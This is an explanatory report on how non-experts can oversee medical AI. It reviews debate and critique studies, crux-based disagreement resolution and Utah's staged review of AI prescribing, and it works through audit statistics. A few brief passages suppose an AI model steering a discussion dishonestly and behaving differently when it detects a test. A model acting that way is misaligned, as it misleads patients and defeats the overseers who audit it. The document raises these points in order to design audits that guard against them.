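Other results suggest that judges did learn something from the debates. When Carro and colleagues combined this group with people who had read a debate before a group discussion, 61.3% of the judges were right after the debate. Accuracy also rose with confidence. About 28% of the judges were at least 85% confident, and three-quarters of them were right. Some link between confidence and accuracy is an improvement, because people who read single AI answers to medical questions could not tell when their guesses about the source were wrong. But a one-in-four error rate among the most confident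 judges would still be alarming in a decision about cancer treatment.

### Votes and panels

Combining several people's judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote among small groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study. Voting increased the improvement because it magnifies a group's tendency to be right or wrong. If three people make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 66% of the time when each is right 61% of the time, but only about 37% of the time when each is right 41% of the time.

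Discussion did not have the same effect. In groups that talked after reading a debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A family deciding between two treatments might do better if everyone wrote down an answer and a confidence level before anyone spoke, although relatives who share beliefs and sources are less independent than strangers recruited online.

The study has important limits. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside specialist verified them. The questions were about facts, but a patient often has to weigh several uncertain facts against one another. In a further test, Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related point the debate had not covered. The judges were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

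The evidence for patients leaving the judging to another AI is less encouraging. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, AI judges instructed to adopt the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the human judges. An AI judge's success seems to depend heavily on the model and the instructions.

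When all three AI judges on a panel were copies of the same model, a judge who alone held the right belief gave it up in 26% of cases, while one who alone held the wrong belief gave it up in 18%. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong beliefs more often than right ones. A patient who asks the same chatbot in three separate windows has therefore not consulted three independent advisers. Goldman made the same point about the disciples of a single guru.

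### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues investigated when a weaker AI judge benefits from debate. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of that model could agree or disagree with it as a critic. The weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. Their comparison was fairer to consultancy than the others because no model had to defend an answer the researchers had chosen.

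In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without testing it.

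In the successful pairs, the main benefit was that judges accepted wrong answers less often. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and a judge can run a program to see whether it works, which has no simple equivalent in medicine. Still, the result suggests that patients could check a model's advice with little effort by asking a second model for one critique and then looking up its specific claims. They will probably gain little if they treat the critique as just another opinion.

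### Reducing a disagreement to one point

Debaters have no reason to simplify a dispute, since a confused judge may still vote for them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which the two AIs cooperate. At each turn, both look for the "crux", the premise or reasoning step that explains why they disagree. They examine the evidence on that point, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the conversation and chooses an answer.

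The researchers used very hard exam questions on which two advanced models had given different answers and one of them was right. They tested two pairs of advisers, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and the Chinese models GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Small AI models acted as judges. On average, the results were:

| How the judge reached an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without advice | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
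| After reading two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| After the AIs tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| *For comparison: always accepting the better adviser's first answer* | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing at random between the two advisers' answers. The cooperative procedure did considerably better, but still slightly worse than always believing the better adviser. The judges could not have followed that rule, because they did not know which adviser was better. Its success is still good evidence for Goldman's view that a track record can be more useful to a novice than an exchange of arguments.

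The judges also contributed very little. The two advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. Its final answers were right only about 63% of the time, so more than a third of those agreements must have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". In each of these cases, one adviser had started with the right answer and the other had persuaded it to switch, so the judge saw agreement instead of a disagreement that might have served as a warning.

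The exact point on which two models disagree is therefore more useful to a lay overseer than their eventual agreement. Knowing only that the models discussed a question and now agree gives a patient little reason to trust them. If the patient is shown the point of disagreement, they may be able to check it before the models settle it.

### A dispute about a drug

Suppose a 79-year-old woman with weak kidneys asks two AI models whether she should take a drug to prevent a stroke. The first recommends the drug and cites a large trial in which patients who took it had fewer strokes. The second advises against it because the drug could make her bleed. Both answers sound reasonable, and her daughter, who has no medical training, can't tell which is better.

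The daughter shows each model the other's answer and asks what they agree on and what single fact would change their minds. Both accept that the trial was well run and found fewer strokes, and that the kidneys remove much of the drug from the body. They disagree about whether the trial's benefit would apply to someone whose kidneys work as poorly as her mother's. The dispute has narrowed to whether the trial enrolled such patients.

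The daughter can check much of this herself. She can search for the trial to confirm that it exists, because some older models often invented references. A trial's published report normally lists who was allowed to take part. If this trial excluded people whose kidneys filtered less than 30 millilitres of blood a minute, and her mother's latest result is 24, it did not include patients like her mother. Bowman and colleagues' participants used the same method when they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

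Even this check can mislead, because doctors estimate kidney function with more than one formula, and the formulas can give noticeably different results for a small, elderly person. The daughter might compare her mother's laboratory result with a limit from the trial that was based on a different formula. A pharmacist could tell her in a minute whether the two numbers are comparable, which is much easier to find out than which of two long arguments is right. Ben Riley did something similar when he wrote to the researchers whose work his father's AI report had cited.

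If the trial excluded patients like her mother, the first model's main evidence does not cover her, but the second model has not shown that the drug would harm her. The drug might still prevent strokes in people with weak kidneys, perhaps at a lower dose. To judge that, the daughter would need to know how the drug behaves in the body and whether there are other trials neither model mentioned. If the trial did include such patients, it may have included too few to show whether they benefited as much as everyone else.

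Some disagreements can't be resolved by checking a document. A doctor who has watched the woman get up from a chair may think she is likely to fall, which could cause serious bleeding if she takes the drug. The daughter can ask what the doctor noticed, but she can't compare it with what she has seen in thousands of other patients, as an experienced doctor can. The neonatal nurses who recognised infections before blood tests detected them could not at first explain what they had seen. If a lay overseer accepts only claims she can look up, she will tend to ignore this kind of knowledge, even when it is the best evidence available.

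The procedure also depends on the models being honest. A model could steer the discussion towards a point it can win and away from the one that matters. Jiang and colleagues assume that their advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would undermine both their procedure and debate.

Researchers could test this approach on real medical disagreements. They could collect past cases in which two models gave conflicting advice and later events showed which was right. They could then randomly assign lay judges to read the two answers, a debate, or a summary of the crux with the documents needed to check it. Later events, rather than expert graders as in sandwiching, would supply the correct answers, so the experiment could include cases in which the doctors had been wrong.

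### Errors that both models share

Rahman et al., Carro et al. and Jiang et al. all designed their main experiments so that one of the two answers was right. Patients can't assume that one of two answers is right. Two models that learned from much the same text may make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

Suppose two models each give wrong advice in 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong in about one case and will disagree in about 18. A lay overseer who settled every disagreement correctly would be left with about one error. If the models share eight of their ten mistakes, they will disagree in only four cases, and the same overseer would be left with eight errors, only two fewer than if she had used one model. She would also see the models agree in 96 cases, which would probably make her trust them more.

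Choosing models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but those models still learned from many of the same textbooks and journals. Doctors learned from those textbooks too, but a doctor's opinion adds different evidence because the doctor has examined the patient. If the models, the doctors and the literature all share a mistake, questioning will not reveal it, and it will show only in what happens to patients.

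## Utah's staged review of AI prescribing and what a sample can show

Utah lets AI systems prescribe some medicines while doctors check a shrinking share of the decisions. One system, from Doctronic, renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Another, from Nolla Health, began issuing initial prescriptions for acne in October 2026. Once a system has passed the first stage, it can send a prescription without waiting for a doctor, whereas in the Nairobi clinics a clinician always made the final decision.

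### How the two programmes work

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Taking part does not mean the state endorses the product.

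Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and opened the service to patients in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine's label. The software checks the details against an outside prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether any necessary laboratory tests are up to date. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the patient to a doctor. The software cannot start a new medicine or change a dose, and it does not handle controlled substances. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a reporter's attempt to renew a normally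 eligible medicine. The software rejected the request and transferred the reporter to a doctor. The reporter then declined the prescription because of a recent refill.

Nolla's software has a harder task because it must assess the patient's skin and choose the first treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software uses facial images and structured clinical data and can select only preapproved treatments. The programme covers adults, excludes severe acne and offers no oral medicines. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month.

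Both companies have to go through three stages of review:

| What the doctor does | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients under the original agreement | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

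The office has since made Doctronic's first stage stricter by requiring 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* counts 192 medicines on the list, so the original 250 renewals would have averaged 1.3 per medicine, and doctors might not have checked some medicines at all. The office also removed two medicines from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets.

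The office says a company's system ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, as well as the required number of patients, before the company can advance. Doctronic's agreement lists this rate among its benchmarks but gives no passing figure.

### Early results and the doctors' objections

About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk to patients as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet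 have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

At that point, a clinician still had to authorise every prescription. The lack of incidents is therefore evidence about the software and the clinicians together, and careful clinicians could have made poor software look safe. The update also omits the number of renewals it covers, and ten renewals without an incident would be much less reassuring than 10,000.

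Medical bodies have objected to the programme. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned about the agreement late. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the board strongly recommended suspending the programme. The state replied the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

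Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected more specifically that renewing a prescription is not low-risk paperwork, because someone may have to notice an overdue laboratory test, a new side effect or an interaction with another medicine.

Public Citizen's objection can be tested, regardless of doctors' professional interest in who may prescribe or Doctronic's commercial interest. Doctronic's software asks patients whether their tests are up to date, and some patients won't know. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether the service should have to consult the health records kept by a patient's regular doctor. The Office compared the advantages with the information clinicians normally have when renewing a prescription, which is a fair comparison, since many renew without speaking to the patient.

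The state could estimate how much the missing records matter by drawing 200 renewals at random, obtaining the full records and counting how many of the renewals a doctor with those records would have refused. Ordinary review may not reveal this if the reviewing doctor sees only the patient's conversation with the software, because the doctor would also miss anything the patient forgot to mention.

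### What a run without serious errors can show

Suppose a doctor reviews *n* prescriptions and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this result would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

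| Prescriptions reviewed without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage, for one group of medicines) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% |

The first 100 patients can therefore reliably reveal only frequent problems. If Nolla's software made a serious error with one patient in 100, the first stage would still have a 37% chance of finding none. Finding none in 500 patients would be much better evidence, since that would almost never happen at that error rate. But the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 0.6%, which would mean 600 serious errors if the service later treated 100,000 people. The true rate could be far lower, but 500 cases are too few to show it. A single serious error among the 500 would raise the upper bound to about 0.95%.

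The calculation also assumes that the doctor notices every serious error. If the doctor notices only half of them, the upper bound after 500 clean reviews doubles to 1.2%. Doctors may also become less careful as the reviews go on, for example by reading a prescription quickly after approving 90 sensible ones. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, discuss how people can come to rely too much on an algorithm or start to ignore its alerts. Only 51 of the 274 sets of randomised trials they reviewed dealt with such changes.

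Utah could measure how often the reviewing doctor misses errors by adding some prescriptions with known errors to the first stage, when nothing reaches a pharmacy without approval. If the doctor caught 18 of 20, the state could estimate that about a tenth of real errors of that kind were getting through, though 20 cases would give only a rough figure.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but software tends to repeat a mistake with similar patients. Suppose that only 25 of Nolla's first 500 patients have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see. Even if the doctor finds no errors among them, the error rate for such patients could be as high as 11%. Similarly, if a Doctronic group of blood-thinning medicines advanced after 230 renewals of aspirin and 20 of apixaban, a more powerful drug, the upper bound for apixaban alone would be 14%. (These numbers are invented.)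 The overall bound of 1.2% would apply only to a similar mix of patients and medicines.

In the last stage, doctors review only a small share of the prescriptions. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a week and a doctor reviews 20 of them (these figures are also invented). An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would happen about every five weeks but would appear in the sample only about once a year. The sample is better for detecting when a common error becomes more frequent, for example after a software update. The doctor could find more errors by choosing unusual patients, but then the sample could not be used to estimate the overall error rate. A sensible programme would review some cases at random and others because they looked risky.

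The first two stages give the state much the same information but protect patients differently. In the first, the doctor can stop a bad prescription. In Nolla's second stage, the doctor reviews prescriptions daily, so a patient may start the treatment before anyone notices a mistake. That may be an acceptable risk for a mild acne cream, but a day's delay in catching a mistake could matter for a blood thinner.

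### Why agreement with doctors cannot show that the AI is better

Physicians who review the software's decisions can find departures from accepted practice, such as renewing two medicines that interact badly or treating a different skin disease as acne. This review may be all Utah needs to decide whether to relax its supervision, since the state doesn't have to show that the software is better than a doctor.

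Such a review could not show that the software prescribes better than doctors, because the doctor's opinion is the reference standard, as it was in the studies of Watson for Oncology. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in real cases. In the remaining cases, the clinicians may have caught a mistake, made one themselves or preferred another cream that would have worked equally well.

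High agreement can also be easy to achieve. If doctors would give nine in ten patients with mild acne the same cream, software that gave it to everybody would match their choice 90% of the time. Agreement is likely to be higher still if doctors see the software's choice first, because approving a reasonable suggestion takes less effort than choosing a treatment themselves.

The reviewers also have ties to the companies. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, is on the team of physicians overseeing the company's programme. An employer has little to gain from a reviewer who finds many faults. This doesn't make the reviews wrong, and the state says it verifies the key figures in companies' monthly reports.

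In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study that came closer to comparing its AI with doctors. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, co-wrote the study, which used 500 online urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%, so differences in diagnosis seldom changed the recommended treatment. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI superior in 36.1% of them. The proposal does not report how often they judged the clinician superior, so the result could range from a lead for the AI, if the remaining cases were all ties, to a loss of nearly two to one, if the clinician was better in all of them.

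### An audit of the disagreements

A lay overseer, such as a state official without medical training, could commission a check that could show either side to be better. The check would focus on cases where the two sides disagree, as Hooper and colleagues proposed for diagnostic tests. The numbers in the following example are invented.

An AI service and a group of doctors each consider the same 1,000 requests to renew a blood pressure medicine that can affect the kidneys and blood potassium levels. For each patient, they decide whether it is safe to renew the medicine at the same dose or the patient needs an appointment first. The doctors work as they normally would and do not see the AI's answers. Both record their answers before the evidence is available and cannot change them afterward.

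If the answers differ, the patient has a blood test and a blood pressure check within three days, before anyone changes the dose. The overseer has already published the limits that will decide who was right. Suppose these are the results:

| Answers | Patients |
|---|---|
| AI and doctor agreed | 880 |
| They differed, and the tests favoured the AI | 75 |
| They differed, and the tests favoured the doctor | 30 |
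| They differed, and the tests did not settle it | 15 |

An ordinary physician review of these patients would have reported 88% agreement and 120 possible errors by the AI. The audit shows that the AI was right in most of the disagreements that the tests could settle.

To find the difference in accuracy, the overseer does not need to know who was right in the 880 cases of agreement. On a yes-or-no question, two advisers who agree are either both right or both wrong, so these cases add the same amount to both scores. If both were right in *s* of them, the AI has *s* + 75 correct answers and the doctor has *s* + 30. The difference is 45 whatever the value of *s*. Based on the resolved disagreements, the AI's accuracy was therefore 45/1,000, or 4.5 percentage points, higher. (Leaving the 15 unsettled patients out of the total would make it 4.6.)

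The AI might have been lucky. If the two were equally accurate, each settled disagreement would be like a coin toss, and each side could expect to win about half of the 105. McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues list for comparing paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the split departs from this. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(75 − 30)² / (75 + 30) = 2,025 / 105 ≈ 19.3

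If the two advisers were equally accurate, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of audits and reach 19.3 in fewer than 1 in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's advantage is about 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

The AI may have been wrong in some of the 15 unsettled cases, so the overseer should also calculate the worst case for it. If the doctor had been right in all 15, the score would be 75 to 45. The AI's advantage would fall to 3 points, with an interval from about 0.9 to 5.1, and the test would give 30²/120 = 7.5. Luck alone would still produce a result this large in fewer than 1 in 100 audits. With 23 unsettled cases, the worst case would have missed the usual 5% threshold, so an auditor has to work hard to get every patient tested.

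The overseer could also look for shared mistakes by testing 100 patients chosen at random from the 880 on whom the AI and the doctor agreed. If the tests found none, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on their rate at 3%, or about 26 of the 880.

By the same arithmetic, Nolla's first 500 patients could establish little about superiority, even if doctors recorded their own choices first. At 96% agreement there would be about 20 disagreements, and the AI would have to be right in at least 15 of them to pass the 5% threshold. Someone would also have to determine whether the AI or the doctor was right in each case, which is hard for acne because only the result of the treatment the patient received can be seen.

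### What the audit can miss

The blood pressure example is unusually favourable because a quick test can settle most disagreements. Many medical questions are never settled. A patient with dizziness may recover without anyone learning the cause, or an elderly patient may die without a post-mortem examination. If an AI is good with clear diseases and poor with vague symptoms, an audit that drops every unsettled case will make it look better than it is. The worst-case calculation guards against this only when few cases are unsettled.

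Treatment can also hide who was right, since a patient who recovers after taking an antibiotic might have recovered without it. The evidence will tend to favour whoever controls the treatment. A doctor who suspects a disease can order the test that confirms it, but if only the AI suspects it, nobody may test for it, and the AI's warning will look like a false alarm. Giving the same tests to every patient on whom the doctor and the AI disagree would correct this. Settling a dispute about treatment requires a randomised trial, probably with many more patients.

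McNemar's test also counts every disagreement equally. Many of the AI's 75 wins might have saved patients an unnecessary appointment, while one of its 30 losses might have been a renewal for a patient with a dangerously high potassium level. The overseer should count such grave errors separately and decide beforehand how many would stop the programme. Suppose the AI made four and the doctor made one. A split at least that uneven would occur 38% of the time if both were equally prone to grave errors, so the audit could not show which was more dangerous. Four grave errors in 1,000 renewals could still be a good reason to stop. If the AI made none, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.3%, but only if the auditors had also checked the cases where the AI and the doctor agreed. To learn about rarer errors, the state would have to collect incident reports from the whole programme for years.

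A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Invented cases often look tidier than real ones, which could reveal the test, and the company might take extra care with any case it knows an auditor will examine. The overseer can reduce this risk by drawing the 1,000 cases at random from ordinary requests after the AI has answered them, so that neither the model nor the company could have identified the audited cases from the requests. Such a sample could still miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

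Any result also applies only to the version of the software tested. McKinney and colleagues advise evaluators to specify a locked version and to run cases repeatedly, because a model can give different answers to the same question. A live audit has to score the AI's first answer, since that is what the patient would have received. Repeated runs can then show how much that answer depended on chance. After a major update, the overseer would need at least a smaller audit of the new version.

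### Which steps need a doctor

A person without medical training could run most of this audit, but would need independent medical help at several points:

| Step | Lay overseer | Independent medical help |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Decides which service and which patients to examine | Checks that the question matters and that a test can answer it |
| Collecting the answers | Draws the cases at random, stores the answers and prevents changes | Looks after patients if either answer suggests danger |
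| Settling disagreements | Publishes the rule in advance and makes sure that every case is accounted for | Sets the limits and interprets borderline results without knowing whose answer was whose |
| Counting grave errors | Applies the stopping rule | Defines a grave error and identifies each one |
| Comparing the scores | Does the arithmetic, including the worst case | None |

The medical helpers should not work for the company or be among the doctors in the comparison. They don't need to be better at medicine than the AI, because they mostly have to compare a test result with a limit they set before seeing any answers. But if they set the wrong limit, the audit could favour the wrong adviser, and the overseer would probably not notice. It would be safer to have two experts propose limits separately and then check whether the choice of limit changes the audit's result.

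If a doctor spent ten minutes on each request, 1,000 requests would take about 170 hours, and the tests would add to the cost. A family could not pay for that, but a state agency or an insurer could. Utah has already made some of the necessary arrangements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to give de-identified patient data to auditors the office has vetted. The office also plans to have outside evaluators examine new proposals before it approves them.
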